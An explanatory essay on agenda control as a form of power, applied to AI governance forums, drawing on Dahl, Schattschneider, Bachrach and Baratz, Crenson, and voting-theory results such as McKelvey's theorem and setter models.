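# Agenda control as a form of power in AI governance

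## What agenda control is, and where AI governance is discussed

Agenda control is the ability to decide which questions reach a decision-making body, how they are worded and in what order they are considered. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI systems, the AI Security Institute. It announced in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This changed the range of questions before the institute without a vote on any rule about biased AI.

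An agenda is the set of questions a body will consider, as distinct from all the questions somebody wants it to consider. Cobb and Elder (1971), in *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, made a similar distinction between the broad range of controversies that a political community accepts as legitimate and the concrete items that a particular institution has scheduled, such as a court's docket. The scheduled list is always shorter, partly because officials have limited time and tend to give it to old items that were never settled. Officials also choose which issues to hear, and they sometimes agree to hear a colleague's issue in return for a hearing for their own. Cobb and Elder hypothesized that political conflict grows more frequent and more intense as the gap between the two lists widens.

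Every decision-making body leaves most questions off its agenda, so an omission alone is weak evidence that anyone exercised power. Showing that someone did requires comparing what the body did with some idea of what it would have done otherwise. The best-known definition of power in political science starts from that comparison.

### Power as winning decisions

Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B in so far as A can bring B to do what B would not have done anyway. A useful statement about someone's power, Dahl thought, has to cover four things: its base (the resources A can draw on, such as a president's veto), its means (what A does with them, such as threatening the veto), its scope (which of B's actions respond) and its amount. Dahl measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

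M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the chance that B does it if A does not act. Dahl gives the example of a student who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from the professor leaves that chance unchanged, M is zero, and the professor has no power through polite requests over whether the student reads the book. If a threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98.

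The same calculation applies to agendas if "the thing" is taking up a question or leaving it alone. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said that the renamed institute's work would not change. If he was right, M was close to zero and the announcement described what the institute was already leaving out. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* saw a significant narrowing, and said the government had earlier committed to tackling some of the omitted risks through the institute. Kyle and the critic disagree about p₂, what the institute would have studied without the announcement, which nobody can observe directly.

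Dahl preferred to study things people could observe. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Dahl complained that theories of a hidden elite can survive any evidence, because if the visible leaders turn out not to rule, the theorist can suppose a second group behind them, and then a third. Dahl tried to avoid this problem in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. Opinion Archives' *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, describes its core as an effort to identify everyone who took part in decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations between 1955 and 1959. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl counted as most influential the people who successfully initiated proposals. They were different people in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city, a view political scientists call pluralism.

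Counting successful proposals misses the ideas that people never put forward. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff returns to the transcripts of the original interviews, in which Harold Grabino, a city redevelopment official, told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing got done in town without the support of the First New Haven National Bank. If Grabino was right, people would have learned to drop ideas the bank disliked before proposing them, and the count would not show the bank's influence. Political scientists use the term "anticipated reaction" for staying silent on an issue because one expects to lose, or to be punished for raising it. Grabino's remark is one official's opinion, and Dahl distrusted such claims about people behind the scenes. Domhoff has other evidence, including archival records of a Yale trustee lobbying the federal government for urban renewal money.

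### Organization as the mobilization of bias

E. E. Schattschneider described what such a count misses a year before Dahl's *Who Governs?* came out. According to the handbook abstract *E. E. Schattschneider*, he was arguing against the group theory of politics then in fashion, which explained policy by the competition of organized interests. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of *The Semisovereign People*, Schattschneider (1960) observed that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts but can fight over very few. Institutions select among them, and they don't treat all conflicts alike, just as the rules of football don't treat all violence alike. He wrote that "organization is the mobilization of bias," a phrase later writers took up. It means that the rules and habits of any organization let some conflicts in and keep others out.

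Schattschneider's 1957 address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, already used the phrase. It also described the simplest way of controlling an agenda, which is to provide no arena for a conflict, or no public agency with the power to act on it. People who want action then have nowhere to bring the matter to a vote. The 1960 chapter gives more room to a subtler technique, replacing one conflict with another. In the 1890s, opponents of the Populists, a movement of American farmers, revived the old antagonism between North and South and so split the movement's southern branch from its western one. The opponents did not have to defeat the farmers' demands on the merits, because voters who had been allies on farm policy were now divided over a different issue.

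An agenda can be biased without anyone acting in bad faith. Schattschneider thought that a political system that tried to exploit every tension in the community would break apart, so institutions cannot exist without some bias. The 1957 address presents the idea as a way of looking at politics, which cannot be proved, rather than as a tested finding. That leaves it open to the complaint Dahl made about hidden elites. Researchers can use the idea to decide where to look (the rules of procedure, the missing agency, the quarrel that took the place of another), but they still have to show that a particular rule kept a particular question off the agenda.

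Later writers sorted these arguments into three "faces" of power, with victory in an open decision as the first.

- The second face is keeping a challenge from ever reaching a decision, which Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, described as limiting decisions to "safe" issues.
- The third face, which Steven Lukes added in 1974, is shaping what people want, so that they never raise the challenge.

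The numbering makes Dahl's view of power look narrower than it was. Baldwin points out that Dahl and the economist Charles Lindblom wrote about agenda control in 1953, well before the critics did. Cobb and Elder quote another early passage, in which Dahl guesses that the magazine publisher Henry Luce had perhaps ten thousand times more control than Dahl himself had over the alternatives debated in a national election. Baldwin thinks Dahl and his critics disagreed mostly about method, meaning what a researcher should count, and little about the concept of power itself. That seems right, because someone who stops a committee from discussing a subject it would otherwise have discussed has power over the committee by Dahl's own formula.

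### A seat, a vote and the agenda

People who complain of exclusion often don't distinguish between being in the room, having a vote, and being able to put a question on the agenda. A person can have any one of these without the others.

In the European Union's work on AI standards, setting the agenda is separate from drafting and voting. The EU's AI Act lays down requirements for high-risk AI systems, and technical standards specify how companies can meet them. According to a presentation circulated to EU governments, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a joint committee of the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC is writing those standards because the European Commission, the EU's executive, requested them. Experts on the committee draft the text, and national members vote on it. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, national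 members had approved the first standard, on quality management, by mid-2026. But the Commission's request defines the committee's task, and neither drafting nor voting gives anyone the right to change that request.

Members of the same committee can have unequal influence over its drafts. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that in October 2025 their technical boards had asked the committee to form a small group of already-active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Experts outside that group remained on the committee but had less influence over the wording.

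Someone can also set the agenda without any formal power to decide. Dahl imagined a corporation whose president announces new policies and gets instant compliance from the top officials, but every one of those policies came from the head of the sales department. Voters, by contrast, often have the formal power to decide but don't set the agenda. Schattschneider remarked that Americans hold more elections than the rest of the world put together, yet there are millions of issues on which they cannot vote, or cannot vote at the time and in the terms they would choose.

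### Five kinds of forum

People argue about AI governance in many forums. Five kinds matter most here, and they differ considerably in what they produce and who has the formal right to set the agenda.

| Forum | What it produces | Does that bind anyone? | Who formally sets the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, such as Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) | Joint declarations by governments and promises by companies | Not in law | The host government, usually after consulting other participants |
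| Government safety institutes | Tests of AI models, research and advice to officials | Generally no; ministers or regulators decide what to do with the findings | The government, through a mandate (the official statement of what a body is to work on) |
| Standards bodies | Technical documents on how to build, test or manage AI systems | Use is voluntary, but EU law rewards companies that follow a harmonized standard | The members, who approve new projects; for the AI Act, the Commission's request defines the task |
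| Treaty and UN bodies | Treaties, resolutions and expert reports | A treaty binds the states that ratify it; most resolutions and reports bind nobody | Member states, usually working from a draft by a chair or secretariat |
| Company boards and advisory councils | Corporate decisions from boards, recommendations from councils | A board's decisions bind the company; a council's advice usually does not | The board's chair, often with the chief executive; for a council, usually the company that created it |

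The third column can mislead, because a company that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the law. A harmonized standard is one that the Commission has requested and then accepted. A company can show compliance another way, but then it has to make the case itself. The standards have also affected the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that late standards were among the problems that led the Commission to propose amendments to the Act in November 2025.

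The last column records only who has the formal right to set the agenda. In the British case this is the government, since the AI Security Institute is part of it. The institute's official page now places it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and gives its mission as providing governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The minister excluded bias from the institute's work, although the mission statement does not.

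When one forum drops a question, another may still address it. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament that the department dealt with bias and free speech "in other places", and cited a program called the fairness innovation challenge (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Political scientists call the institution that handles an issue its venue. Moving an issue to a new venue can be a sensible division of labor or a way of quietly dropping it, depending mostly on whether the new venue has the staff, money and access to act on it.

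### Frontier risk and present harms

In these forums, people who work on frontier risk and people who work on present harms accuse each other of taking up too much of the agenda more often than any other groups do. Frontier risk means severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as help with building weapons or the loss of human control over the systems. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do: discrimination, surveillance, and harm to workers and children.

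The first group worries that daily controversies will use up the time governments still have to prepare for an irreversible disaster. Advocates for people AI is already harming reply that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from damage with known victims. The critic quoted by UKAuthority made a version of this point, citing the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, on well-established harms from bias, discrimination and lost privacy. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, was among those objecting in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

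Schattschneider wrote that what people want more becomes the enemy of what they want less, so he would have expected a fight like this. His point makes each group's charge that the other is crowding it out plausible, but it doesn't show that either has lost attention to the other. That depends on how scarce time and money are in the forum concerned.

The two labels also overlap more than the quarrel suggests. The British government's list of serious risks for the institute included chemical and biological weapons, which are frontier risks by any definition, but also fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute was to have a new team whose work would include stopping abusers from using AI to make sexual abuse images of children. This is a present harm, and it stayed on the agenda because the government treated it as a matter of crime and security.

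## Nondecisions: keeping an issue from ever being decided

In 1962, a year after Dahl's study of New Haven came out, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized it in "Two Faces of Power". Stone (2006) notes that they did not defend the rival school either. Its leading figure, Floyd Hunter, had identified the powerful people in a city by their reputations.

1. People who get their way in an open, contested decision have power. Dahl was right about this.
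2. Before any contest begins, Schattschneider's mobilization of bias has already sorted the disputes.
3. Some people do better out of that sorting than others, and they can work to keep it in place.
4. Anyone who uses an institution's values, rules or habits to confine decisions to "safe" issues therefore has power as well, perhaps without ever winning a vote.
5. A researcher who starts from the decisions a city made will miss this second kind of power.

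Bachrach and Baratz concluded that researchers should first study an institution's rules and dominant values, then ask who gains and who loses from them, and only then look at the decisions.

The third step is the easiest to doubt, because someone can benefit from a rule without having made it, defended it or even noticed it. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) complained that Bachrach and Baratz did not separate covert control, where somebody keeps an issue off the agenda, from general bias, which may not be aimed at anyone. For example, a standards committee that meets only in English disadvantages some experts, whether or not anyone intends this.

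### What counts as power, and what counts as a nondecision

In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz defined "power" more narrowly than Dahl did. On their account, A has power over B only if the two want different things and B gives in for fear of a penalty. They imagined an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has authority, and the gun makes no difference. If the man is a saboteur who runs for the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force, which Bachrach and Baratz regarded as a sign that power has failed. They reserved "influence" for cases where B goes along without being threatened or convinced, for instance out of admiration for A.

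Suppose a member of an AI advisory panel withdraws a proposal because the chair objects. Under Dahl's formula, the chair has exercised power, whatever the member's motive. Bachrach and Baratz would want to know whether the member feared losing the seat, deferred to an admired colleague, or was persuaded by the chair's reasons. Outsiders have much less to complain about if the member was persuaded.

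Bachrach and Baratz changed their definition of a nondecision. In 1963 they wrote that values, rules, power relations and force could, alone or together, stop a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. The existing bias could be enough to do this without anyone deciding anything. In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, they defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, presents this change as an answer to critics who said that nobody can verify a "non-event".

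The 1970 book also says that opponents can suppress a demand before anyone voices it, keep it hidden, stop it before it reaches the body that could act on it, or wreck it when officials carry out the decision. The last lies outside agenda control because the body has already considered the question by then.

### Ways of keeping an issue out

*Power and Poverty* lists four forms of nondecision, from most to least direct: force, threats or co-optation, appeal to an existing norm or procedure, and changing the rules. Co-optation means winning over challengers by giving them a place or a benefit. The table adds anticipated reaction and lists co-optation separately from threats because the two look different in practice. All the examples are hypothetical.

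| Form | Hypothetical example in AI governance | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Police detain the organizers of a petition against face recognition the night before a parliamentary committee chooses its topics | Arrest records and witnesses |
| Threat | An AI company warns a university that it will withdraw free computing time if the university's delegate proposes a standard on training data | Messages, or the delegate's testimony |
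| Co-optation | A ministry gives its loudest critic on welfare algorithms a paid seat on a panel whose mandate leaves out welfare | The appointment letter and the mandate |
| Existing norm or procedure | The chair of treaty talks refuses a proposal on AI at borders because the deadline for new items passed the day before | The ruling, and whether earlier late items got in |
| Changing the rules | After unions submit an item on workplace monitoring, the organizers of a summit start to require ten government sponsors for each new item | The date of the new rule and the names of those who asked for it |
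| Anticipated reaction | An engineer leaves a proposal to delay a product out of the board's papers, because the chief executive fired the last person who suggested a delay | Perhaps a deleted draft, perhaps nothing |

Most of these acts can also have innocent explanations. Committees need deadlines, and ministries often appoint critics because they want to hear from them. The chair's ruling in the fourth row looks more suspect if three friendly governments had filed late the year before without objection.

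In their own research in Baltimore in the 1960s, Bachrach and Baratz found mostly the milder forms. Lukes summarizes the research as showing how the mayor and business leaders deflected the demands of black residents by making certain appointments, setting up task forces on poverty and backing certain welfare measures. He thought this account inadequate because it recorded individual decisions and largely left out how the inactivity of leaders and the weight of institutions had for years kept black residents from even trying to enter city politics.

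### Anticipated reaction

Bachrach and Baratz took the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political scientist Carl Friedrich and first used it to warn against seeing power where there is none. If a US president sends Congress only bills that most members will like, Congress may pass every one, but that perfect record would not show how much power the president has over Congress.

The same reasoning can also reveal power that leaves no record. Bachrach and Baratz took their example from a study by the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman of a small rural town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that most of its leaders were not professionals, and that it traditionally settled town business unanimously. Bachrach and Baratz admitted that the administrators had made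 a decision, but nobody else had made one against them. The case therefore fits the 1963 definition well but the 1970 one badly.

Fear of how others will react can constrain the powerful too. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, noted that Springdale's village board gave way whenever a local club gathered enough support for a measure, because its members feared rival candidates at the next election. He also cited research in Seattle, where most of the businessmen reputed to run the city favored a law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to support it publicly, and the measure lost.

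It is often unclear who is anticipating whose reactions. In New Haven, a commission of prominent citizens never objected to Mayor Richard Lee's plans for urban renewal, and Dahl took this as one sign that the commission followed the mayor's lead. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that Lee might have proposed only what the commission would accept. Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work, replied that local people had come to see the commission as controlled by the mayor. He also showed that the program was large. By one measure, it came to about $790 per resident in 1966, against an average of about $54 across all cities.

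A mayor who feared business would probably not have built so much. But businesses may have wanted a large program, and its size doesn't show what kinds of renewal Lee never proposed. The commission's silence is consistent with both readings.

### Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson tried to get past this problem by comparing cities. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), he asked why many American cities took so long to make a political issue of their dirty air. As Lukes recounts, Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social makeup of the population could fully explain the differences between cities. He then compared two neighboring Indiana cities with equal pollution and similar populations. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962.

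East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organization when it passed its ordinance. Gary had a strong party organization and one dominant company, U.S. Steel, which had built the town and was responsible for its prosperity. According to Crenson, the company's reputation for power was at first enough to stop anyone from raising the issue of air pollution. Later it frustrated attempts to raise the issue, and in the end it affected the content of the ordinance, although U.S. Steel took almost no part in the debate. One activist remembered executives who would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way, and wished there had been a fight because something might then have been accomplished. The issue finally came up in Gary largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act.

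Dahl's formula needs a small change to fit this case, because U.S. Steel hardly acted at all. The useful comparison is between a town with such a company and a town without one, and East Chicago is a rough example of the second.

Crenson then analyzed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended to be less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, or where industry stayed silent about it. Strong party organizations usually held the issue back too, since clean air is not a specific benefit that a party machine can hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, which Crenson attributed to the party's ability to use the issue to bargain with industry.

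Crenson also found that issues affect one another. Where business development was a local concern, dirty air tended to get less attention, but issues whose benefits everyone shares tended to help other issues of the same kind. Anyone who cites Crenson to argue that one AI risk crowds out another has to account for both findings.

The study gives good reason to think that Gary could have acted earlier, because a similar town with the same smoke did. Its evidence on why Gary waited is weaker. The towns differed in both the number of steel companies and party organization, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. The survey helps, but it reports associations, and a reputation for power may partly reflect how many local people depend on one employer for their jobs. Residents of a company town might keep quiet about smoke because they would rather put up with it than risk the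 jobs. Lukes thinks it more than plausible that Gary's citizens would have preferred clean air, but he assumes that cleaning it would not have raised unemployment.

Debnam instead complained that the survey reduced 51 communities to "little more than statistical artifacts". Debnam thought inaction bears on community power if someone can show it was intentional. That would be hard to show for U.S. Steel, whose executives may have kept quiet as a tactic or because nobody was pressing them.

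### The pluralist objection

Pluralists thought the study of nondecisions was misconceived. Nelson Polsby argued in 1963 that every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not happen, so somebody has to choose which of them matter. He was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get, but not outcomes that an outside observer picked without regard to what the residents wanted.

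A two-day AI summit leaves out thousands of subjects, and a critic who says one was suppressed may think so only because they care about it more than anyone else does.

Merelman's *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* applied Dahl's objection to theories of hidden elites to the theory of nondecisions. Merelman argued that the theory treats both conflict and its absence as evidence of an elite, since it can explain the absence by saying that the elite is so strong that nobody dares to challenge it. Merelman also doubted that an elite would rule only by preventing things, because political activists and senior officials tend to have causes of their own and have to put questions on the agenda to pursue them.

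Wolfinger objected that the 1970 definition, read literally, makes every victory by a decision-maker a nondecision, including a victory in an open vote after a long debate. The Baltimore examples strengthened the suspicion that anything could count as a nondecision. Bachrach and Baratz had included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. They also included the business association's warm support for racial integration, arguing that it deepened the split between middle-class and militant black residents.

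Lukes reports another of Wolfinger's points. Suppose a theory predicts that people in a certain position would protest if left alone. If they don't protest, researchers can't tell from their silence whether somebody exercised power over them or the theory is wrong.

### What the replies can rescue

Lukes answers that someone may have exercised power even when it is hard to show that they did. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular omission. Three kinds of evidence help with that judgment.

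The most direct evidence of a nondecision is a grievance that somebody has voiced. In 1970 Bachrach and Baratz told researchers to look for complaints both inside the political system and still outside it. If they found none, they should presume that people agreed with the existing arrangements. Polsby was prepared to accept something close to this, so the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Lukes thought the test was too narrow because people may have learned not to form the grievance at all.

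An act that kept an issue from being considered is also good evidence, provided that "nondecision" does not cover ordinary defeats. The simplest way to fix the 1970 definition is to count only acts that prevent a body from considering a question, which would exclude proposals that the body debated and voted down. This answers Wolfinger's complaint about victories but not the one about task forces and integration, where an investigator would still have to identify the question that was never considered.

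Countless things do not happen in any given place, and comparison with similar places is the best way to identify which of these non-events matter. Crenson knew that a steel town could regulate its smoke because East Chicago had done so. Even Wolfinger cited, in a footnote, another scholar's suggestion that comparison might identify a place's non-events.

### Four questions for an alleged nondecision

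The dispute suggests a working list of questions to ask about any claim that someone kept an issue off an agenda. None of the writers above proposed the list in this form.

1. Did anyone raise the issue? A letter, a submission or a speech will do, and so will a complaint that circulated privately at the time. This keeps the observer from choosing the issue alone.
2. Who could have admitted it? This means the person or body with the formal right to add the item, and anyone able to block it in practice. A critic who blames a company for the contents of a government's agenda has to show how the company got such a hold on it.
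3. What act or rule kept it out? The answer should be something with a date or a text, such as a ruling, a warning, a deadline or a scope clause.
4. What would probably have happened otherwise? Good evidence includes similar bodies that took the issue up, or the same body before the rule changed.

Tumin and Edelmann, in *AI Power at Tempo*, argue that AI systems now help determine what people in an organization see, and what gets priority, before anyone deliberates. They call this a fourth face of power. If a ministry used such a system to rank the replies to a public consultation, an issue could drop out of consideration because of a setting that no official remembers choosing.

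The fourth question can mislead when two obstacles are each enough to keep an issue out, a problem Lukes discusses in general terms. Suppose that a summit's host and its largest guest would both have refused to discuss military AI. Each government could truthfully say that its own refusal made no difference. Lukes therefore asks what would have happened without A and without the other sufficient causes. By that test, both governments exercised power.

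The list also helps to distinguish a nondecision from other reasons a body never acted on something. For example, a government safety institute might never test how companion chatbots affect teenagers. If nobody has thought of such a study, the omission is neglect, and the remedy is to suggest it. If the institute's board discusses a proposal for the study and votes six to three against, it has openly rejected it. The losers may think the decision terrible, but they got a hearing and know whom to blame. If the director returns the proposal unread, under a new rule that every study needs the consent of the company concerned, that counts as a nondecision.

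Handing the issue to another body is harder to classify. If the institute passes the proposal to a children's regulator that has neither the staff nor the legal right to demand data from companies, the transfer works much like a refusal, except that nobody has to give reasons.

The fourth question is usually the difficult one, as the British government's exclusion of bias from the work of its AI Security Institute shows. The first three questions have fairly easy answers in that case, but Peter Kyle and the critic disagreed on the fourth.

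### A topic that nobody proposes

Anticipated reaction is the hardest case for the list. A hypothetical international panel of forty experts writes a yearly report on AI for governments and settles the outline by consensus. One government pays a third of the costs, and its police use face recognition on a large scale. In four years, no member has proposed a chapter on face recognition. When a journalist asks why, several members answer that everybody knew the funder would never allow it.

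The minutes don't record anyone raising the issue, so an investigator would have to look for other traces from the time, such as an early outline with the chapter crossed out, or emails in which members discussed the issue and gave up. The members' statements to the journalist are weaker evidence, because experts criticized for an omission have a reason to blame somebody else. If there are no such traces, Bachrach and Baratz's own test suggests that the members were not very interested.

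Under a consensus rule, the funder's delegate could have blocked the chapter, but so could any of the other thirty-nine members. Some of them may come from countries whose police use the same cameras.

Whether the funder suppressed the topic depends on how "everybody knew". Perhaps an official of the funding government once told the chair that the money depended on leaving policing alone. That would be a threat, and it could keep the topic off the agenda for years after the official retired. Or the members may have wrongly guessed that the money depended on it. Bachrach and Baratz allowed for this in a footnote on "misanticipated reactions", where a person grudgingly does what another seems to want and later learns that there would have been no penalty for refusing. In that case, the consensus rule and a rumor would have kept the topic out, and it would be unfair to say that the funder suppressed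 it.

In an awkward case in between, the funder has heard the rumor, finds it convenient and says nothing. Lukes allows that people can exercise power without knowing the consequences of what they do, as long as they could have found out. By that standard, the silent funder, who does know, has certainly exercised power, and so has a funder who could have learned of the rumor by asking, but not one who had no way of hearing about it.

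To answer the last question, an investigator could look at similar panels funded by other sources. If two of them covered face recognition in the same years, this panel might well have done so too, though two panels are a small sample and may differ in other ways. Together with a traceable warning and a crossed-out chapter, that would be enough to call this a nondecision, even though nobody refused anything. The members' remarks to the journalist would, on their own, support only a suspicion.

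One member could settle much of this by proposing the chapter, because the panel would then have to accept it or somebody would have to refuse it on the record. But that member alone would bear the risk of finding out whether the rumor was true, which may be why nobody has proposed it in four years.

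## Control over order, admission and offers: what voting theory proves

Once an issue is on the agenda, someone still decides which proposals the members compare, in what order, and whether anyone may amend them. Those choices can change the result even if every member votes freely and nobody changes their mind. Since the 1970s, political scientists have proved several of these effects mathematically. The main problem with research on nondecisions is that researchers have to guess what would have happened otherwise. A theorem avoids this problem because the answer follows from its assumptions, but real committees only partly meet those assumptions.

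### The order of votes

Suppose an international AI forum has three blocs with equal numbers of votes and must choose one priority for the year. The options are a commitment on frontier risk (F), rules on present harms (H), and a program to help countries adopt AI (A).

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | H | A |
| 2 | H | A | F |
| 3 | A | F | H |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer F to H, blocs 1 and 2 prefer H to A, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer A to F. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each bloc's own ranking is consistent.

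The chair puts two options to a vote, then puts the winner against the remaining one. If the first vote is H against A, H wins and then loses to F. If it is F against H, F wins and then loses to A. If it is A against F, A wins and then loses to H. Whichever option enters last wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can choose the result by saving the option they want for the second vote.

This assumes that each bloc votes for whichever of the two options it prefers, without thinking ahead. When F comes last, bloc 2 has a good reason to think ahead, because F is its worst outcome and it can see that H would lose to F in the final vote but A would beat F. If bloc 2 votes for A in the first round, A wins both votes.

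A chair who wants F can still get it when the blocs think ahead, by putting A against F first and then the winner against H. Bloc 3 likes A best, but A would lose to H, which bloc 3 likes least. So bloc 3 votes for F, and F then beats H. To do this, the chair has to know how far ahead the blocs are thinking as well as what they want.

### McKelvey's theorem

The three rankings above look contrived, and for a long time political scientists treated such cycles as a curiosity. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that they are almost unavoidable once a decision involves two or more issues. In this model every possible proposal is a point on a map. One axis might be the strictness of rules on frontier AI and the other the amount of money for adoption. Each member has an ideal point and prefers whichever proposal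 lies closer to it. The theorem can be put like this:

*If a group decides by simple majority, and every proposal loses to at least one other, then for any two points x and y there is a finite series of proposals that starts at x and ends at y, in which each proposal beats the one before it.*

The second condition nearly always holds on a map with two or more dimensions. Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that, if the number of members is odd and no two share an ideal point, an unbeaten proposal must lie exactly on one member's ideal point. The other members' ideal points must pair off on opposite sides of it along straight lines. A small change in one member's views usually upsets this balance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the theorem to much more general preferences.

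The theorem seems to give unlimited power to a chair who knows everyone's preferences and can make as many proposals as they like. Such a chair could lead the group to any outcome, even one that every member likes less than the starting point. Palfrey (2005), in *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, describes the proof as containing a recipe for doing this.

Miller's version of the recipe uses median lines, which are lines across the map with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side. The smallest circle that touches every median line is called the yolk, and it marks the rough center of the group. Unless some proposal is unbeaten, every proposal loses to another one further from the center of the yolk, so the chair can work outward one vote at a time. Any point also loses to every point much closer to the center, so once the chair has gone far enough out, they can reach the destination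 in a single vote.

The same geometry limits the chair, because one vote can move the outcome outward by at most twice the radius of the yolk. If the radius is 2 units, getting from the center to a point 40 units away takes at least ten votes, and successive proposals may have to jump from one side of the map to the other. Few chairs could carry out such an agenda. In simulations with randomly scattered members, the yolk shrinks as the group grows beyond about a dozen. But Miller also shows that it can be much larger when members form two tight camps of nearly equal size. A forum split between members concerned with frontier risk and members concerned with present harms might look like this, and its chair could then move the outcome farther with each vote.

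Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out a simpler obstacle to agenda control. Parliamentary procedure in English-speaking countries normally brings in the status quo at the last vote, so the final proposal has to beat it directly. The chair therefore gains nothing from a long chain of votes and does best by offering only their favorite among the proposals that beat the status quo.

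### Voters who think ahead

Voters' foresight can also limit the chair's power when there are many options. Shepsle and Weingast proved in 1984 that if the chair has to announce the whole list of proposals in advance, far-sighted voters can prevent many outcomes. But chairs often decide what to propose next after seeing how the last vote went. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied that case and found that the chair can get the outcome they want even if voters think ahead.

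One of their examples has four policies, three voters and a setter who makes proposals but does not vote. The setter ranks the policies w > x > y > z, and the status quo is z, the setter's least favorite. The voters rank them as follows:

- Voter 1: z > w > x > y
- Voter 2: x > y > z > w
- Voter 3: y > z > w > x

All three voters prefer z to w. With three rounds of voting, the setter nevertheless gets w, by proposing y, then x, then w.

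Working backward from the final round shows why the voters go along. In that round, the setter will propose the policy it likes best among those a majority prefers to whatever is then in place. From z that is y, from y it is x, and from x it is w. If the voters reject y in the first round, the setter still has two rounds to move them from z to y and then to x. If they accept y, the setter can reach w. So the first vote is effectively a choice between x and w, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. The second vote offers the same choice. Nobody ever gets to vote for keeping z for good, because the setter can always make another proposal.

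The general result requires enough rounds of voting and, for every policy except the setter's favorite, another policy that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that this second condition almost always holds when policies are mapped in three or more dimensions, and that a setter can make it hold by adding side payments to the proposals. The voting must also end eventually. In earlier models where members could reopen the question forever, the setter had much less power. Ali and colleagues therefore conclude that a setter gains from inventing a deadline where none exists.

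### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

A setter can also do well with a single vote on a single issue, where cycles don't arise. If members judge proposals on one scale and anyone may make a proposal, the option that beats every alternative is the ideal of the median member, who has as many members on one side as on the other. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal asked what happens when only one person may make a proposal, such as a school superintendent who proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject.

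Suppose members vote on how strict AI rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. The status quo is 10, the median member wants 40, and the setter wants 90. The status quo is 30 points from the median member's ideal, so that member will accept anything from 10 to 70. Members who want stricter rules than the median also prefer 70 to 10. The setter therefore proposes 70 and wins, assuming indifferent members vote yes.

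If the status quo lies below the median and the setter wants at least this much, the strictest proposal that can pass is:

strictest passable proposal = 2 × median − status quo

| Status quo | Strictest proposal that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 10 | 70 |
| 30 | 50 |
| 40 | None stricter than the status quo |

A worse status quo strengthens the setter because members keep it if they refuse the setter's offer. The median member will accept as much as 70 when the status quo is 10, but no more than 50 when it is 30. By Dahl's comparison, the setter's power over the outcome in the first case is the gap between the 70 that passes and the 40 that would have passed if anyone could have made an offer.

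People who want strict AI rules can therefore hurt their own cause by helping to pass a modest one. If the modest rule moves the status quo from 10 to 30, a setter who shares their views can later get only 50 instead of 70. The median member should welcome the modest rule, partly as protection against the setter's next offer. Romer and Rosenthal found a similar paradox in public spending. Most voters may be better off if the law lets officials raise some tax without a vote, because officials who need approval for every dollar can threaten voters with no service at all.

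Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon's school budgets as a test. In simplified terms, when voters rejected a budget, the district fell back on an amount based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6 percent a year. This amount varied widely between districts and did not depend on their current spending, so researchers could check whether a lower fallback led to larger approved budgets.

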